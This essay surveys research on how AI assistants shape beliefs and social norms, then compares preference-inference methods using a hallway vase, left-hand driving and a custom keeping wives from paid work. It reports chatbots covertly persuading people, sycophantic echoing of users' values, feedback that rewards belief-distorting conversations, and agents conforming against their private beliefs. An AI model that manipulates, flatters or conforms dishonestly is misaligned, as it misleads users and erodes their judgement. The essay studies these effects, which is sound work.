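Qiu and colleagues also had 100 copies of a small language model hold opinions on a topic and repeatedly consult an AI authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. This simulation is weak evidence about people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments and reconsidered their positions. None of the models reproduced the people's starting positions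 or how they changed their minds.

The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,062 users and a site offering OpenAI's GPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured their variety, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these areas fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. They then followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between them. Variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

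The hypothesis predicts a drop at an update, but a new version also differs from the old one in ability and style, which may change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The variety of topics people raise with a chatbot is also a poor measure of the variety of their values. Someone who stops asking about elections and asks only for help with a sermon may hold the same views as before.

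### How strongly AI pulls on people

Nobody has measured α for a real assistant, but experiments give some idea of how much chatbots influence people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. Shopping assistants that moved 1% of the families on the street would preserve the old norm only if support for change was barely above the tipping point.

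Kalla's chatbot tried to change people's views, whereas the assistants in the DeepMind model pull people back towards views they already held. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, some participants talked to an AI that tried to strengthen their political views and others to one that tried to weaken them. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that they ever increased it. That counts against a strong anchoring effect, at least in politics, though a few conversations are very different from years with a personal assistant.

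Moral judgements may be easier to move. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale, and was 4.7 two weeks later. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same acts again. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they would have shown little drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but the study is small.

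Ordinary conversations may have briefer effects. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Those who first talked the dilemma through with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything put more weight on personal interests than those who read a fixed AI-written text. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task.

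Two studies of the AI assistant Claude by its developer, Anthropic, and collaborators show how a loop might start without any attempt to persuade. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, analysed 308,210 conversations on subjective matters. Claude mostly supported users' values, often repeating them back, and strongly resisted them in only 3% of conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Distorted beliefs were the most common type, but severe cases of these made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. In separate feedback data, however, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion higher than average. A developer who trained the next model on such ratings would reward it for impairing people's judgement.

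AI may also make people more alike in how they express themselves than in what they think. A 2025 review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argues that models trained on a narrow range of writing produce a narrow range, which then shapes what users expect. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested for homogenization in code from Kaggle, a site that runs data-science contests. Contestants' code had become more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had.

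All of this research concerns what people say, write or believe. The canteen AI changed what half the customers ate by moving a dish, without speaking to anyone. An AI that sets payroll defaults or decides which job applicants a manager sees can entrench an arrangement without changing anyone's opinion. Small effects in chatbot experiments are therefore little reassurance about such an AI.

### How AI could loosen a norm

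AI could also make norms easier to change. On the street with the expensive presents, an AI could privately ask the families whether they would give small ones if at least 70% of the street did the same. It would announce the result only if enough families agreed. No family would have to risk the embarrassment of switching alone, and the norm could end in one December. The parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet did something similar without AI.

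An AI could also reveal that a norm has less support than people think. Correcting husbands' beliefs about their neighbours' views had some effect in Riyadh, and a chatbot could do this for many communities at little cost. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, using a language model to ask group members questions designed to uncover disagreements they haven't noticed, while avoiding subjects on which they have already openly disagreed. The tests used simulated participants, so they can't show whether real employees would admit to disliking a custom.

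*When Bots Join the Team* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis in which simple automated agents improved coordination in human groups. But better coordination doesn't necessarily lead people to the arrangement they want. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents influenced the shared expressions that groups of people settled on. Under some conditions, the groups agreed strongly, but on expressions that were more abstract and less informative. An observer who inferred people's preferences from those expressions would partly be measuring the agents' influence.

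AI agents may also be as reluctant as people to challenge a norm. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) placed agents built on eight language models in 100 social scenarios, gave them private beliefs opposed to the local norm, and told them to balance honesty with social awareness. The agents conformed between 64% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. When a dissenter spoke up, others followed in 48% of cases with GPT-4o, but in fewer than 26% with most of the other models. If employees sent such agents to discuss the birthday envelope, the agents might well praise it. Agents told to report their employees' private views, whatever the others said, might do better.

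## Ways to use the evidence without deferring to it

An AI can learn from the state of the world without treating that state as something to preserve. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, and three cases show how they differ. A robot is carrying a parcel down a hallway, and a vase stands on the shortest route. An AI advises the transport ministry of a country where everyone drives on the left. An employment agency's AI decides which vacancies to send to married women in a town where custom keeps wives out of paid work.

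### Treat the state as one source among several

A robot can learn what people want from the state of a room, and also from what they tell it, how they correct its movements and when they switch it off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each of these as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as a choice. Someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do was worse than stopping. For the state of a room, the options are all the states that the person could have brought about in the time available.

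Like RLSP, the method treats people as noisily rational. If r(c) is the reward from the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the probability that the person chooses c is

P(c given r) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum covers every option in the set, and β is higher for people who more reliably choose the better option. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the robot multiplies their probabilities. After Alice's five trips in the earlier example, the intact vase was 7.2 times as likely if she was careful as if she was indifferent. Suppose she also pulls the robot's arm away from the vase, which a careful person is three times as likely to do. The odds rise to about 22 to 1, and the robot's confidence that she is careful rises from 88% to 96%.

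This works well for the vase, but for the road and the custom the result depends on which options the AI thinks people had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the paper's simulations, mistakes about the options often did no harm. The robot did worst when it imagined a very good option that the person never had and also overlooked some that the person did have, which could lead it to believe the opposite of the truth.

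The town's custom can mislead an AI in exactly this way. Suppose a wife would face 5 points' worth of disapproval if she took a job, but the AI assumes she could take one without any. With β = 1 and invented numbers, the chance that she stays at home is:

| Options | If a job is worth +2 to her | If a job is worth −2 to her |
|---|---|---|
| As the AI imagines them (no disapproval) | 12% | 88% |
| As they really are (disapproval costs 5) | 95% | 99.9% |

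Given her real options, her staying at home is almost no evidence about whether she wants a job, but given the imagined ones, it shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4 towards her not wanting one. Similarly, drivers' real options are to keep left or to meet the traffic head-on, so their keeping left is little evidence that they prefer the left.

Multiplying the evidence also goes wrong if several pieces have the same cause. A wife may stay at home, and tell her neighbours she likes it there, because she fears disapproval. An AI that counted these as separate evidence would become too confident that she likes it. Sources can also conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants healthy avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may eat cake because she gives in to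 temptation. If a robot is confident in its reading of both her words and her behaviour, every possible reward looks very unlikely on one or the other, and multiplying them probably produces nonsense. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the robot widen its range of beliefs instead, though a wider range gives it less guidance about what to do.

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) helps with both problems. People who expect to be tempted sometimes restrict their own options in advance. Milli shows that an observer who ignores temptation can't recover what such people wanted beforehand, but that comparing the sets of options they would choose reveals it. So the lack of cake in Alice's kitchen may be better evidence of what she wants than the cake she eats at a party. In a project on Twitter, Milli treated clicks, likes and replies as noisy signs of whether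 users valued a post, and used a rare but strong signal, such as a request not to see something, to work out what the noisy ones meant. The employment agency could similarly use anonymous answers from some wives to learn what staying at home usually means in that town.

### Take limits from the state and goals from people

A robot that learns from the state of a house may pick up tasks as well as limits. Having inferred that Alice likes to harvest apples, it might go and harvest them when she has asked for something else. Shah and colleagues suggest dividing the inferred reward into the task she was doing, such as going to the black door, and the conditions she kept to while doing it, such as not breaking vases. They call these conditions the frame. The robot would drop her old task and combine the frame with its new instruction:

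θ_final = θ_frame + λ θ_spec

Shah and colleagues suggest finding the frame by modelling a person with several goals, or several people with different goals, and looking for what stays the same. If the residents of a house walk down the hallway to different rooms and all avoid the vase, avoiding it is probably a limit and not a goal. They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

But a custom also stays the same while people's goals differ. Drivers with different destinations all keep left. A self-driving car should treat keeping left as a limit, but the ministry's AI might wrongly conclude that drivers would hate to change sides. In the town, the baker, the teacher and the bus driver all have wives at home, so the agency's AI would treat the custom as part of the frame. If a married woman then asked for work, it might look only for jobs she could do without anyone noticing. The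 division protects whatever people have in common, including a rule that most of them enforce and that harms the rest.

### Ask when the evidence and the instruction conflict

Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot tell Alice about any conflict and ask her what she wants. Suppose she tells it to clear the hallway because a sofa is arriving. The intact vase suggests that she wants it kept safe, so the robot should ask where to put the vase.

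Too many questions would make a robot useless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nobody wants a household robot that has to learn how they would like their walls painted before it will bake a cake. They would let the robot start on its task and pause only before an action that closes off something people may turn out to want. For an action a, they measure this as

Impact(a) = average of max(Q(do nothing) − Q(a), 0) over the possible rewards

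Q is the total reward the robot can still expect after the action. Moving the vase to a shelf has almost no impact, because anyone can move it back. Throwing it away has a large impact if there is a fair chance that Alice wants it.

A question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the robot does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robot loses 10 points for breaking the vase if Alice cares about it and none if she doesn't, and loses 3 points for walking round it. A robot that is 88% sure she cares will walk round the vase anyway, so asking saves only 0.36 points on average. If it is only 50% sure, asking saves 1.5 points. In the hallway, the robot should usually walk round without asking.

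Asking is more useful when the possible answers lead to different actions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant booking one of four flights for Alice. The cheapest costs $1 and takes nine hours, the fastest costs $9 and takes one hour, and the other two fall in between. She says she wants the fastest, but she has usually bought cheap ones. Each of the four flights is best for some balance between money and time, so the assistant should ask her before booking.

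The designers also have to decide what kind of question the robot should ask and what it should ask about. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, the robot learned most from demonstrations at first, and later from asking people to compare two options. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues in which a robot can change some features of its surroundings freely but must ask a supervisor about changing others.

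None of this helps if the AI sees no conflict between its instructions and the evidence. Suppose the agency's managers tell it to send married women only a few hours of cleaning work. The town's households seem to want the same thing, so the AI has no reason to ask. The AI also has to ask the right people, since the managers can't speak for the women. In the road example, asking one driver would be pointless because that driver can't change sides alone. The ministry would have to ask the country whether everyone should switch together.

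### Ask why the present level should be best

People's answers can depend on what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a study of electricity customers in California, some with a reliable supply and others with a less reliable one. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the reliable group, 60% chose the service they already had and 6% chose the other group's cheaper service. In the less reliable group, 58% chose the service they already had and 6% chose the reliable supply. If an AI had asked these customers what they wanted, their answers would mostly have reflected the service they already had.

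Bostrom and Ord developed their test to detect this bias in arguments about human enhancement. If someone thinks raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If they say yes, they should explain why the present level is best. Most levels of most quantities could be improved by a small change in one direction or the other, so it would be a coincidence if the present one could not. Chesterton's rule about the fence puts the burden of explanation on the person who wants change, but this test shifts it to anyone who resists change in both directions.

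Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible explanations:

- Something has adjusted the quantity to a good level, as evolution has adjusted the size of the heart to the size of the body. An office thermostat that the staff adjust every day passes the test for a similar reason.
- Changing would cost too much. They think it unclear whether the United States should adopt the metric system, even though few people doubt that it is better.
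- A change might do far more harm than good, and nobody can tell in advance.
- The change would benefit only people who would not otherwise exist, and on some ethical views we have no duty to create better-off people.

Their Double Reversal Test takes such explanations into account. In the town, suppose five wives in every hundred have jobs, and a laundry that employs two of the five is about to close. The town creates two new jobs to replace the ones that will be lost. Years later the laundry reopens, and seven wives in every hundred are working. Would it be good to abolish the two new jobs to get back to five? Anyone who approved of creating them and would not now abolish them has a strong reason to think that creating them would have been good even if the laundry had never closed.

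The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it doesn't apply to whether to break a vase. Driving on the left is also a poor fit because there are only two sides. But one can still ask whether the country should switch to the left if it had always driven on the right. If not, the reason to stay on the left is the expense and disruption of switching, rather than any advantage of that side. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord think, and that they overlook one way of meeting the burden of proof.

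A more serious limitation is that extreme views can pass the test. Someone who thinks that no wife should have a job would welcome a fall from five working wives in a hundred to none, so they don't have to explain why five is best. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that a consistent opponent of enhancement may also pass. They apply the test only to consequences and leave open whether other moral considerations matter. For example, a woman may have a right to take a job regardless of how many working wives would be best for the town.

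### Check whether support survives the facts

Some of the support for a custom may rest on a false belief about what other people think, as it did among the Saudi husbands. An AI could ask people privately for their own views and their guesses about everyone else's, show them what the others actually said, and ask again. If support falls sharply, the AI should give much less weight to how people behaved before.

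The result is harder to interpret if support doesn't fall. Drivers already know that everyone else keeps left and approves of it, so the facts wouldn't change their support, but they would support keeping right just as firmly if everyone else did that. For the vase there is nothing to check, since Alice's wish to keep it probably doesn't depend on what her neighbours think.

Kazeev and Phan discuss a broader version, which asks people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider this a real improvement over relying on people's immediate reactions, but warn that existing beliefs can still distort the answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that somebody also has to decide what counts as full information. The agency's AI could tell women what their neighbours think, what local employers pay or how wives live in other countries, and each might lead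 to a different answer.

More information may also fail to correct an adaptive preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes adaptation from learning because preferences that adapt to an oppressive environment become no better informed or more rational. New facts didn't cause the change, so they may not reverse it. And if the town's husbands still object once they know the facts, their opposition shows only what they want, not what the AI should do.

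### Agree on rules instead of inferring wants

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people they affect. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant would help its user pursue their goals but might refuse to harm someone else. This approach is contractualist, meaning that the rules get their authority from fair agreement. People can agree on a few rules without agreeing on how good every outcome would be, so the AI has less to infer. Where negotiation would take too long, an AI could follow the rules that people would have agreed to.

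*Full-Stack Alignment* extends the project to institutions. A user may want meaningful connection with friends, but a social media platform records that wish as daily active users, advertisers see it as ad impressions, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. An AI that served the user perfectly would still be working inside a company with other aims. The paper therefore proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value" that distinguish lasting values from passing wants and record the reasons behind them. With such a model, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The paper describes these models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

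Negotiated rules suit the road well. Everyone needs a common rule, hardly anyone has a strong reason to reject the present one, and people can change it together if they find a better one. The custom is much harder to handle this way. Kazeev and Phan object that people with unacceptable values may negotiate rules that endorse those values. If husbands and employers wrote the agency's rules, they might well agree not to send wives any full-time vacancies, which would give the custom the added authority of an agreement.

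The best reply is that only a fair agreement counts. On one account in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting position. The choice of starting position greatly affects what each person gets, even when they end up doing the same thing. Suppose a wife values a job at 6 points and her husband values avoiding the embarrassment at 2. If they start from the custom that she needs his permission, he can refuse until she gives him something worth at least 2 points. If they start from her freedom to work, he would have to offer her at least 6 points to stay at home, which is more than her staying home is worth to him, so she takes the job and gives him nothing.

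A more demanding account requires rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A woman has a strong reason to reject a rule that hides jobs from her, while her husband's embarrassment is a weak reason to insist on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also suggests giving priority to the people most directly affected by a possible harm, in this case the wives.

This reply answers the objection only by relying on a moral judgement about which reasons are reasonable, and the negotiation can't supply that judgement. Kazeev and Phan could fairly say this supports their view that agreement needs outside limits. But their own fixed standards would not be enough to protect the women if the custom broke no law.

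### The three cases compared

| Proposal | Vase in a hallway | Driving on the left | Custom that keeps wives out of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the state with other evidence | Walk round it | Keep left, but infer no taste for the left | Give little weight to wives' staying at home and more to what they say in private |
| Take limits from the state and goals from people | Walk round it | Keep left, and perhaps wrongly resist a switch | Wrongly treat the custom as a limit |
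| Ask about conflicts | Walk round it, and ask if it has to be moved | Ask the whole country, not one driver | Ask each woman what work she wants, if the AI notices a conflict |
| Apply the reversal test | No recommendation | Stay on the left only because switching is costly | Ask defenders why both more and fewer working wives would be worse |
| Check support against the facts | Nothing to check | Keep left | Show people what others privately think, then ask again |
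| Follow fair agreements | Follow the household's rules | Keep left until people agree to switch | Send women every suitable vacancy |

The agency's AI can act before it knows what the town wants. If it sends a woman a list of vacancies and she doesn't want a job, she loses a minute reading it, but if it never sends the list, she may miss a job she does want. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reason for pausing before throwing out a vase therefore also supports sending the list, as long as the AI sends it privately.
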